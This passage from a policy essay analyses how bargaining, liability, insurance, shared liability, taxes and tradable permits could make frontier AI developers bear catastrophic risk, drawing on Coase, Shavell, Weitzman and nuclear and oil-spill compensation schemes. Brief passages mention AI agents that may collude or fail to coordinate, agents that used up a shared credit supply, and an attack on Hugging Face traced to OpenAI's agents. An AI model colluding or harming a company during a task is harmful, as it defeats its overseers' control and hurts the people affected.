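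In Ellingsen and Paltseva's example, a family can let others pay for a cable and negotiate access afterwards. A developer might similarly let its rivals pay for a shared safety-testing centre. The result depends on how the bargaining works, including an assumption Ellingsen and Paltseva call debatable, that the family that waits gives up the chance to make its own offer first. In a later article, *Confining the Coase Theorem*, they find that two parties bargain efficiently in their model, but that voluntary bargaining among three or more can fail. A developer can exploit its rivals' restraint even more easily than a family can exploit a cable, because nobody can exclude an outsider from the safety that restraint brings.

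*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) examines agreements between firms about a different harm. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings, but the workers it lays off spend less, which lowers sales at every firm in the sector. In a sector of N firms, each firm bears only 1/N of the lost sales it causes. A coalition of M firms takes M/N of the loss into account, so its members automate less, while firms outside it automate as much as before.

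The table applies their equations to five firms with 100 jobs each. It assumes that automating a job saves 1.1 and reduces the sector's sales by 1, and that the parameter for the cost of integrating AI is 1. Profits are relative to those in a sector with no automation.

| Firms in the coalition | Jobs each member automates | Jobs each outsider automates | Member's profit | Outsider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
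| None | – | 90% | – | −31.5 |
| 2 | 70% | 90% | −29.5 | −23.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 90% | −23.5 | −7.5 |
| 4 | 30% | 90% | −13.5 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 10% | – | 0.5 | – |

The five firms do best as a group if they all join the coalition. But a firm that leaves the full coalition raises its profit from 0.5 to 16.5, and a firm that leaves a coalition of four also gains. Leaving a coalition of three doesn't change a firm's profit, so three is the largest stable coalition. With a coalition of three, the sector automates 66% of its jobs, compared with 10% under full cooperation.

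Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms cannot observe how much their rivals automate, and that retaliation cannot undo automation that has already happened. They conclude that the basic obstacle is the incentive to cheat, not transaction costs, because firms would still have that incentive even if negotiating were free. This distinction depends partly on definitions, since Coase counted the cost of checking that people keep a contract as a transaction cost, and a fully enforced contract would remove the gain from cheating.

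The parallel with catastrophic risk is imperfect. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a firm always gains by breaking the agreement, while in the payoff table at h = 4, a developer loses by abandoning mutual pacing. AI developers might therefore find it easier to keep a deal. But an agreement among all the firms in the paper's model would fully account for their lost sales, while an agreement among all AI developers could still ignore almost all of the harm they might cause.

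Some communities manage shared resources without an outside authority. Dasdan lists conditions that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found helpful: small groups, clear boundaries, the ability to monitor members, and penalties that increase with repeated violations. Frontier developers are a small group, but open-weight models blur its boundaries, and much of each company's work is hidden from the others.

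### Rights against risk

Before developers and the public can bargain over a risk, someone has to decide whether developers have the right to impose it or the public has the right to be free of it. When the risk is death, this choice can change the outcome, and not only who pays, as Coase's theorem implies. A person with $5,000 can pay no more than that to avoid a risk, yet might refuse $1 million to accept it. So if developers held the right, the public might be unable to pay them enough to hold back, but if the public held it, it might refuse to sell them permission. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* calls the starting allocation a constitutional choice. Its author, Krier, leads work on frontier policy at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

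In a 1972 article, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished three ways the law can protect a right. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it from its owner at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take it without the owner's consent but must pay compensation, usually an amount that a court sets. If a right is inalienable, its owner cannot sell it even to a willing buyer.

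A property rule against all risk would forbid far too much. Driving slightly endangers pedestrians and flying endangers the people below, so drivers and pilots would need the consent of everyone along their routes. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how low the chance of violating someone's rights must be for an action to be permissible. Any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and small risks accumulate. If the law allowed each developer decision to carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, a hundred such decisions would carry a combined chance of about 9.5%.

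A liability rule would let developers proceed without first getting everyone's consent. Nozick objected to such a rule in general, partly because people would live in fear of some harms even if they knew they would be compensated. He also thought that people who forbid a risky activity may owe something to those the ban disadvantages, such as a person with epilepsy who is not allowed to drive. This probably doesn't extend to frontier developers, because training the most capable AI models isn't an ordinary part of life as driving is.

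A more basic problem is that compensation works only if someone survives to claim it, a court still functions, and the developer can pay. Courts, compensation funds and insurance can deal with smaller disasters, but not with one that kills everyone who would be owed compensation.

No developer could afford to pay people in advance for exposing them to the risk. Even if a life is valued at $1 million, far below the figures US regulators use, fair payment for a 0.1% chance of death is $1,000 per person, or $8 trillion for eight billion people. The developer and the public would also have to agree on the probability, and the developer has an incentive to argue for a lower number.

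Inalienability fits the worst risks better. It would rule out bargaining over some actions, so no developer could buy permission for them and nobody could be pressured into selling it. Unlike a general right against risk, the rule would need to cover only risks of extreme harm. Someone would still have to decide which actions are too dangerous and stop developers from taking them.

### AI agents as bargainers

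Krier proposes that AI itself could make bargaining easy. Everyone would have a personal agent that knew their preferences and negotiated for them. A delivery truck's agent might pay a fee to residents who mind diesel fumes, or choose another street if the fee was too high. The agents of 10,000 people living near a factory could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting more pollution. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, also predicts that agents will cut transaction costs dramatically.

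Experiments show that AI agents can already handle simple trades. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents negotiated for 69 of the company's employees in December 2025 and agreed on 186 sales of personal belongings, worth just over $4,000, without consulting the employees during the negotiations. In parallel runs, a weaker model represented some employees. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more than the weaker one did and paid $2.45 less when buying, when the median price was $12. People did not notice the difference and rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

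This was a small pilot among colleagues, but the gap matters for bargaining over AI risk. The public's agents would probably run on models made by the companies they were negotiating with, and those companies could keep their strongest models for themselves.

Making negotiation easier also leaves much of the hold-out problem unsolved. Krier suggests that people in a neighborhood privately enter the lowest payment they would take in exchange for allowing, say, a new building. Software would turn these figures into one offer, and everyone would receive the same price if the deal went through. But if everyone must consent, that price has to satisfy whoever asks for the most, and that person can gain by exaggerating. Letting a majority decide would solve this, but it would override the others' right to refuse. Krier also suggests charging people a fee proportional to the price they claim, but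 with a risk of death, those who value their lives most would pay the most.

Agents also don't remove the temptation to free-ride. An agent that serves its owner well will decline to pay for restraint if others are likely to pay for it anyway. Agents could easily handle conditional pledges, in which people pay only if enough others do, but the refund example shows how badly such pledges can work in a large group. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reject a similar proposal to give each worker a bargaining agent, because in their model the uncorrected harm falls on rival firms, and a deal between a firm and its own workers cannot correct that harm.

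Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a larger trial, in which participants in a month-long gathering in California used 239 personal agents in June 2026. AI personas representing the participants divided $10,000 of community money among 35 proposals, though the participants did not confirm the final allocation. Because the fund already existed, the trial does not show that agents could persuade people to contribute to one. Each agent was trying to help its own user, but together they used up a shared supply of AI credits.

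Copyright negotiations give some idea of how bargaining with AI companies works when many people hold rights. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) count about 280 licensing deals between AI companies and rights holders by April 2026, including one with the publisher News Corp reportedly worth more than $250 million. Critics they cite fear that current transparency rules mainly help large rights holders and leave out individual creators. Jurcys and Fenwick think AI agents could negotiate for those individuals, but warn that the agents might also fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude, and propose supervision by humans and institutions. Copyright harm is much easier to bargain over than a catastrophe, since the rights holders can identify themselves and go to court afterwards.

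Krier accepts that agents cannot solve catastrophic risk. A person who intends to release a pathogen will not bargain with the victims, and Krier thinks some dangers should have no price. The state would have to forbid such actions and enforce the contracts agents make about everything else. Krier's main example is a malicious attacker, but an AI developer can impose a similar danger without wanting to hurt anyone, and its customers and investors may be paying it to continue.

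## Liability, insurance and collective claims

A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if nobody bargains with it beforehand. Suppose courts would make any developer that races pay damages, with an expected cost of L. In the payoff table for developers A and B at h = 1, racing then yields 9 − L against a rival that paces and 5 − L against one that races. Pacing yields 7 and 2 respectively. If L is above 3, pacing is better whatever the rival does, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

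Racing also exposes the public to an expected loss of 1,000, so a developer that had to cover all of it would never race. But a developer can pay only what it owns. If the disaster would destroy everything the developer owns, a court could collect nothing, and L would be zero.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a company treats any award larger than its assets as if it were equal to them. For example, someone with $30,000 would lose the same amount from a $100,000 judgment as from a $30,000 one.

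Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion creates a 0.1% chance of $100 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer can lose no more than $1 trillion, so its expected liability is at most $1 billion. A $2 billion precaution that halves the risk is worth $50 billion to society and at most $0.5 billion to the developer. If the developer considers only its own costs, it will not take the precaution. It will also go ahead with a project that earns $5 billion, although the expected harm is 20 times as large.

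The legal rule makes some difference. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that negligence gives a judgment-proof company the stronger incentive to take care, because enough care frees it from liability altogether. If a court would count the precaution in the example as required care, buying it would save the developer $1 billion instead of $0.5 billion, which is still less than the $2 billion cost. The negligence rule also requires the court to know that the precaution existed and the victims to prove that the developer skipped it.

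The largest companies can pay for smaller disasters. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025, so Trout thinks such a liability is extremely unlikely to exceed their means. Startups are less able to pay because much of their value lies in software and staff, which creditors cannot easily sell.

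### Class actions and causation

Some accidents do a little damage to each of many people. If a faulty AI agent costs ten million people $50 each, the total is $500 million, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $50. A class action lets a few victims sue on behalf of all, which brings the developer's expected liability much closer to the total harm.

The victims still have to prove that the developer caused their losses, and in American civil courts they usually have to show that this is more likely than not. Suppose hackers would break into 100 companies in a year without AI, and one developer's model enables them to break into 40 more. If nobody can tell the two groups apart, each victim can show only a 29% chance that the model enabled its break-in, so all 140 lose their cases. If the model enabled 120 extra break-ins, the chance would be 55%, and a court that accepted the statistics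 might make the developer pay for all 220 break-ins.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows how much liability claims can depend on proving causation. Insurers settled a class action over the economic losses of people living nearby, who could easily show what the evacuation had cost them. About 2,000 residents also sued over their health, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled against them for lack of evidence that radiation from the plant had made them ill.

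Victims of AI harm may not know whose model caused it. Hugging Face found out only because OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Several manufacturers had sold the same harmful drug, and the plaintiff could not tell which one had made the pills her mother took. The court allowed her to recover from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. Other courts have been reluctant to extend this rule. It also fits AI poorly, because one developer's model may be much more dangerous than another's.

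The public also cannot claim damages in US federal court for the danger alone. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of future harm is not enough, and that only 1,853 of the 8,185 people in that class action had suffered an injury it recognised. A developer could therefore expose everyone to a 0.1% chance of death without owing anyone damages, as long as the disaster did not happen.

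### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts normally use punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, to punish serious misconduct. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes also using them when an AI system causes harm that a court can compensate, to make the developer pay for the larger, uninsurable risk it took. The developer would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened, while it still existed and could pay.

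Suppose the same weakness also gives the trillion-dollar developer a 10% chance of a smaller accident that would do $100 million of damage. The developer already bears $1 billion of the $100 billion in expected harm from a catastrophe. A 10% chance of paying $990 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident would add the other $99 billion. If the $2 billion precaution halves both risks, it now saves the developer about $50 billion, the same as its value to society.

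The developer could just about pay $990 billion. If the smaller accident had only a 1% chance of happening, the award would have to be $9.9 trillion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. The method therefore depends on smaller accidents being much more common than catastrophes. Some dangerous failures may not cause a smaller accident first.

A developer could also save tens of billions by preventing the small accidents while leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged. Weil acknowledges this danger and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective measures against the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. Courts would have to decide when this was true, and they would need an estimate of the catastrophic risk itself. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which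 the median respondent put the chance of an AI-caused extinction-level event at 5%, and a tenth put it at 25% or more. Awards based on 25% would be five times as large as awards based on 5%. Awards of this size would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses.

American law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm would be constitutional. The ratio in the example is 9,900 to 1. A punitive award of nine times the compensation would be $900 million, which adds only $90 million to the developer's expected liability.

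### When insurers reduce risk

Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for part of the risk in advance through premiums. The change would be small for the trillion-dollar developer. A fair premium for $20 billion of cover against a 0.1% risk is $20 million, which would raise that developer's expected cost from $1 billion to $1.02 billion. For a startup worth $1 billion that creates the same risk, the same premium would raise the expected cost from $1 million to $21 million.

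Whether the startup then becomes more careful depends on whether the insurer can observe its precautions. If the insurer can check them and price them correctly, halving the risk saves the startup $10 million in premiums. If the insurer cannot tell careful clients from careless ones, it charges them all the same. In Shavell's 1986 model, a fully insured company then takes no care, because care costs money and brings the company no benefit. Economists call this weakening of incentives moral hazard. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that when insurers cannot observe care, it may be better to require companies to hold minimum assets, which keeps their own money at stake.

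Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues that insurance could also correct problems other than judgment-proofness. Developers may be overconfident, for example, or may neglect safety research that would mostly help their rivals. An insurer that covered all the leading developers would benefit whenever any of them became safer, so it would have a reason to pay for such research and spread the results. This works only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard that its cover creates. Trout compares two ways of designing a mandate:

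| | Weaker mandate | Stronger mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Mostly small, frequent accidents | Specific catastrophic risks |
| Exclusions | Insurers may leave out catastrophes | Insurers must cover the listed catastrophes |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Only financially strong insurers, and no such subsidiaries |

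Under the weaker mandate, the largest companies would insure themselves through a subsidiary, and no outsider would check their work. The stronger mandate is much harder to meet. Insurers told Trout that cover of up to a few hundred million dollars might cost 6–10% of the insured amount, and Trout expects few or no offers much above $500 million. Developers might therefore have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't, regulators could make insurance companies pool their money and offer the cover jointly.

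Trout concludes that insurers price uncertain risks well once they have recognised them, but do badly with risks they have not thought of. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums on American nuclear plants that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of operating a reactor. The latest government-commissioned report put it at once in 20,000. According to Trout, a 1992 study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But insurers failed to foresee the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, and many did not realise that their business policies exposed them to a pandemic.

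AI may pose many risks of the second kind. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff also doubt that insurers can tell which developers are safer, because cyber insurers have struggled to do this with their clients. Trout replies that an insurer can refuse cover to a developer that lacks basic protections, and that even a crude premium based on the scale of a company's operations discourages it from expanding too fast. Such a premium would slow a race somewhat, but it would not reward a large developer for being careful.

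### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers should have to cover the rest. He calls this shared residual liability. It resembles the guaranty funds through which American insurers pay the claims of a failed insurer. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, which a regulator might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Rivals would then have a reason to watch one another, share safety tools and press the most reckless company to be more careful.

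Suppose the trillion-dollar developer has two rivals of the same size. The three could pay $3 trillion between them after a disaster, so the industry's expected liability for the first developer's risk rises from $1 billion to $3 billion. The $2 billion precaution is worth $0.5 billion to each company, or $1.5 billion in total, which is still less than it costs. With five such companies it would be worth $2.5 billion, and they could all gain by sharing the cost, though each would prefer to leave it to the others. Five companies would still bear only 5% of the expected harm from a $100 trillion disaster, whereas three could bear all of the expected harm from a $3 trillion one.

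These figures assume that the rivals would keep their value. But an AI catastrophe would probably make every AI company's shares collapse and might lead governments to shut down their models, so much of the money could disappear just when victims needed it.

If rivals pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money, that developer has as much to lose as before, which limits moral hazard. Friedman considers making exceptions, because the company's collapse might interrupt important safety work or let a less careful owner buy its technology. Its rivals' payments could then be loans. But a developer that expected to survive this way would have less to fear from causing a disaster.

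It is uncertain how well rivals could monitor one another. They understand the technology better than most regulators, but they cannot inspect unreleased models, where much of the danger lies. A formula based on computing power and revenue may also miss the company that most needs monitoring, since small developers can be reckless. Friedman adds that the scheme depends on the underlying law. Rivals have little reason to care what the first developer does if courts rarely find it liable.

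### Compensation for nuclear, oil and space accidents

Some industries have arrangements for paying large numbers of victims. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers accidents at nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes two layers of cover. The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceed that amount, the owners of all 95 participating reactors pay up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. A further surcharge of up to 5% brings the total to just over $16 billion. If damages exceed that total, Congress must decide whether to provide more.

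The second layer is a working form of shared liability. A company with 20 reactors could owe more than $3 billion for an accident at a competitor's plant. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that operators pay an equal share for every large reactor, so a safer operator gets no discount in this layer, though it would under Friedman's plan. Collecting the full amount would take more than six years because the Code of Federal Regulations limits payments to about $24.7 million per reactor per year for each accident.

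At Three Mile Island, insurers had money ready for families by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and young children leave. Insurers paid about $71 million in total for claims and legal costs. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. This is weak evidence of how the insurance system would cope with a disaster that used up the whole fund.

Nuclear treaties add public money to what the plant's operator pays. Under the Paris and Brussels conventions, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the operator must be able to pay at least €700 million. The country where the plant stands brings the total to €1.2 billion, and the member countries jointly add another €300 million. These amounts took effect in 2022. The agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021) puts the previous minimum for operators at about €6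 million. The United States belongs to a separate agreement, the *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, which would currently add about $57 million for an accident there.

For oil spills from tankers, the shipowner is strictly liable, with a few exceptions such as war, and larger tankers must carry insurance. If this does not cover the damage, the International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds pay victims the rest, up to a limit. The IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025) explains that the money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea. The 2024 levy for the *Princess Empress* spill was about £0.007 a tonne. A company pays the same rate whether it hires careful or careless shippers, so the levy does little to prevent spills.

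The oil-spill compensation system handles mass claims well. The IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 34,063 settled claims from the *Princess Empress* spill alone. However, the system's coverage is incomplete. The main fund has 123 member states, but the United States is only an observer and China has joined only for Hong Kong. The report also warns about unsafe, uninsured ships, including the "dark fleet". An AI fund would have similar gaps if the two countries with the leading developers did not join, or if companies that release open-weight models did not pay into it.

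Under the 1972 space liability convention, a government that launches an object into space, or allows a private company to launch one from its territory, must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. The convention sets no limit on compensation, but victims generally depend on their own government to bring the claim. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada asked for about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay C$3 million.

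| System | Who pays | Most available per accident | Payments so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson | Plant's insurer, then all reactor owners | About $16 billion | About $71 million for Three Mile Island |
| Paris and Brussels conventions | Operator, then governments | At least €1.5 billion | – |
| Oil pollution funds | Shipowner, then companies that receive oil | About $270 million, or $1 billion in countries that join a further fund | More than £770 million since 1978, according to the IOPC Funds |
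| Space liability convention | Launching country | No fixed limit | C$3 million for the 1978 crash |

Several features of these schemes would suit AI. Victims could claim from one clearly identified company without proving negligence, and that company would have to show in advance that it could pay. A standing claims office could pay people much faster than a court. The nuclear rules can also be enforced in ways that a purely private fund's could not. If a reactor owner does not pay its share, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can pay on its behalf, recover the money from the owner's property and suspend its operating licence. AI developers have no comparable licence that could be suspended. A rule like the space convention's could help, because a government that had to pay for its companies' accidents would have a reason to supervise them.

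Other features would suit AI poorly. A reactor stays in one place and an oil slick can usually be traced to a ship, whereas a model can run on thousands of computers and many people can modify it. The limits are also far too low. Price-Anderson's $16 billion is about an eighth of Friedman's $125 billion figure for the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and a thousandth of his $16 trillion figure for the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States. A similar limit for AI companies would cut the trillion-dollar developer's expected liability from $1 billion to $16 million. Trout is less worried about limits, because once liability is large enough, increasing it may do little to make companies more careful. But a limit designed to help a new industry obtain insurance would needlessly protect companies that can already pay much more.

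### AI liability law in late 2026

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a compensation system of this kind for AI. American claims rest mainly on state tort law, the general law of compensation for harm. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two weaknesses: victims usually have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only within narrow limits. American law applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite, and Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* for treating frontier AI development the same way. By February 2026 his plan also included insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026).

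California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but none of that money compensates victims.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective AI system will not have to prove negligence. A court can also presume that the system was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes this too difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be right. But only individuals can claim, and a company is not liable for a product it never supplied. The directive would probably not have helped Hugging Face, which is a company and was attacked mostly by an unreleased model. The Commission also proposed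 an AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025. Negligence claims still depend on the law of each member state.

Legal scholars disagree about how much to expect from liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mostly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on others. He is right that it could do this for accidents whose damages a company can pay. For the largest risks, his argument depends on punitive damages that American courts do not currently award.

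### Objections

Insurance requirements could shut out smaller firms. Shavell's 2005 article shows that such a rule excludes some people whose activity is worth more than the harm it risks, because they cannot afford the premium. Trout would therefore apply the mandate only to frontier developers and, if it had to include smaller ones, reduce the cover they needed. The economist Judson Boomhower found that after Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds against environmental damage, the producers who left the market were mostly small and tended to have poor environmental records, and pollution fell. This suggests that losing some firms can be worthwhile. Exempting small AI companies would also have a drawback if one of them caught up with the leaders.

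Shared liability could also encourage collusion. Companies that must pay for one another's accidents have good reasons to discuss their plans, and they could use those discussions to keep prices high or to exclude a new competitor by calling it too risky. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably be legal under antitrust law, and suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. An exemption would not stop companies from cooperating to avoid liability. If a court ruling against one developer made them all pay, they would all benefit from hiding damaging evidence. Trout cites critics of insurance who report that insurers have sometimes helped clients hide information this way. A regulator with its own access to incident records would make this harder.

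Some harms would leave nobody to bring a claim, or no court to hear it. Trout adds that courts also struggle with harm that is spread thinly over many people or takes many years to appear. Punitive damages for near misses are one answer, because the developer pays while victims and courts still exist. In another paper, Trout suggests that the government could charge developers a premium for disasters too large for any private insurer. In the paper's example, the full premium would be about $99 billion, almost a tenth of the developer's value. Because the government would collect the premium before any harm occurred, it would need an estimate of the risk, but not a claimant or proof of causation.

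## Taxes, tradable permits and safety as a selling point

The government premium that Trout suggests is close to a corrective, or Pigouvian, tax, a charge equal to the expected harm an activity does to others. In the payoff table for developers A and B, a tax on racing would change the incentives just as liability does.

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) say a company can respond to such a tax by doing less of the taxed activity, switching to something less harmful or raising its prices. Where harm is hard to reverse, they favor taxing the activity close to its source, which for frontier AI would mean taxing development more than use. Tax offices already have auditors and enforcement powers, and the US Congress can pass a tax by simple majority where other bills would need a supermajority.

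Setting the rate is much harder. Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of an AI catastrophe "inherently speculative". The trillion-dollar developer in the liability examples has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and should owe $100 billion. If officials put the chance at 0.001%, it would owe $1 billion, and the $2 billion precaution that halves the risk would save it only $0.5 billion. If they put the chance at 1%, it would owe $1 trillion, everything it has.

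Electricity is easier to measure than risk, and Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to how much of it data centres use. But a dangerous experiment can use the same amount of power as a customer's spreadsheet. Companies might also move their computing to a country with lower taxes, or treat the tax as a fee for carrying on as before. But even a tax too small to change what they do could pay for oversight. Congress gave the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at most $10 million for 2026.

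### When a cap is safer than a tax

A government could instead cap the computing power that developers use to make models more capable. If it knew exactly how much that work was worth to them, a cap and a tax could achieve the same result. The economist Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows which does better when the government doesn't know this.

Suppose a developer using x units of computing power would earn 40 − x from one more unit, which would cause 2x − 20 of expected harm to others. The best amount is 20 units, where the earnings and the harm from one more unit both equal 20. The government can cap use at 20 units or charge a tax of 20 per unit. However, the true earnings are either 6 higher or 6 lower on every unit, and only the developer knows which.

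If they are 6 higher, the best amount becomes 22. The cap holds the developer at 20, while under the tax it expands to 26. Compared with the best amount, society loses 6 under the cap and 24 under the tax. The losses are the same if earnings are 6 lower. The table repeats the calculation for other kinds of harm:

| Expected harm from one more unit | Loss under the cap | Loss under the tax |
|---|---|---|
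| Rises steeply (2x − 20) | 6 | 24 |
| Rises gently (0.5x + 10) | 12 | 3 |
| Rises gently, and is 6 higher or lower whenever earnings are | 0 | 27 |

In Weitzman's formula, the advantage of a tax over a cap is σ²(c − d)/(2c²), where σ² is the variance of the government's error about earnings, c is how fast earnings per unit fall and d is how fast harm per unit rises. A cap is better when d is larger than c. Uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula because it affects both methods equally. It favors a cap only if harm tends to be unexpectedly high when earnings are unexpectedly high, as in the last row. That seems likely for AI, since a breakthrough that makes further work more profitable may also make it more dangerous.

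Whether harm from AI rises steeply is less clear. A known danger threshold would favor a cap, as in Weitzman's example of the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming. But if the threshold could lie anywhere within a wide range, each step within that range adds about the same expected harm, as each missing chip did in the Magdeburg experiment. This favors a tax. The argument for a cap is strongest if danger accelerates as models improve, or if profit and danger rise together.

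The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell object that Weitzman's result assumes a fixed tax rate. In the steep example, a developer that had to pay 2x − 20 for each further unit would choose 22 units when earnings were high and 18 when they were low, which is best in both cases. Weitzman thought such schedules too complicated to use. Kaplow and Shavell reply that a government could also adjust the rate after learning that it was wrong, though with catastrophic risk it might learn this too late.

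### A trade between two developers

Under a cap with tradable permits, an authority issues a fixed number of permits, each allowing one unit of the capped activity, and developers can buy and sell them. Suppose A and B receive five each. A sixth and a seventh unit would earn A $8 billion and $6 billion, while B's fourth and fifth units earn it $5 billion and $4 billion. If B sells A two permits for $5.5 billion each, A gains $3 billion and B gains $2 billion. The total stays at ten units, and the authority does not need to find out which developer could use the permits best.

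The trade leaves the public no worse off only if every unit is equally dangerous. If a unit adds a 0.03% chance of catastrophe when A uses it and 0.01% when B does, the trade raises the total from 0.20% to 0.24%. To prevent this, the authority could require A to hold three permits for every unit, but only if it knew both risks.

Computing power is the easiest thing to count. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log everything they run so that auditors can tell how much computing power goes to capabilities research. They think their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Even a perfect count would not capture gains in efficiency. If developers learn to train the same model with half the computing power, ten permits allow what twenty did before, so a cap meant to limit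 catastrophic risk would have to keep shrinking as efficiency improves. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) treats efficiency as the goal because it is concerned with access and sustainability.

A permit could instead cover a gain in capability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without using up its permits. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

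Trading also tends to move permits to whichever developer is most optimistic about its own safety. Suppose one more unit would earn either company $6 billion, and a catastrophe would cost either one $1 trillion. If A puts the chance of catastrophe from that unit at 0.1%, it will pay up to $5 billion for a permit. If B puts the chance at 0.5%, it will pay at most $1 billion. This is a good result if A really is safer. But if the two are equally dangerous and differ only in their guesses, the work goes to the company with the lower guess, and the lowest guess tends to fall as more companies bid. Permits for estimated risk would make this worse if companies supplied their own estimates, because A would need only a fifth as many permits as B for the same work.

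Somebody also has to issue the permits and stop anyone who works without them. *AI 2040*, a scenario its writers offer as a recommendation, not a prediction, gives this job to governments. In it, the United States and China act to delay superintelligence until 2040. As *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes the plan, countries cap their production of robots and computing power, auction permits and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would find this charge harder to avoid than a tax on existing machines, because they must buy permits before they build anything.

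Without a common authority, each country would choose its own controls. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that each would apply the original formula to its own costs and benefits. In the steep example, harm per unit would rise by 0.5 instead of 2 for a country that suffered a quarter of the harm, so that country would choose a tax even though a cap would be better for the world.

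### Making defeat less costly

Developers would race less hard if they had less to lose by falling behind. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise now to donate a large share of any extremely large future profits. The promise costs little today because such profits are unlikely.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this promise to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. If the winner gives away a share τ of the prize, enmity falls from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τw). The number w is 0 if developers value the donation as much as winning the prize themselves, and 1 if it is worth nothing to them. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, e = 1 and µ = 1.5, giving away half the prize has these effects:

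| Value of donated money to the teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No clause | 1 | 52% |
| Same as winning it | 0.5 | 30% |
| Half as much | 0.67 | 38% |
| Nothing | 1 | 52% |

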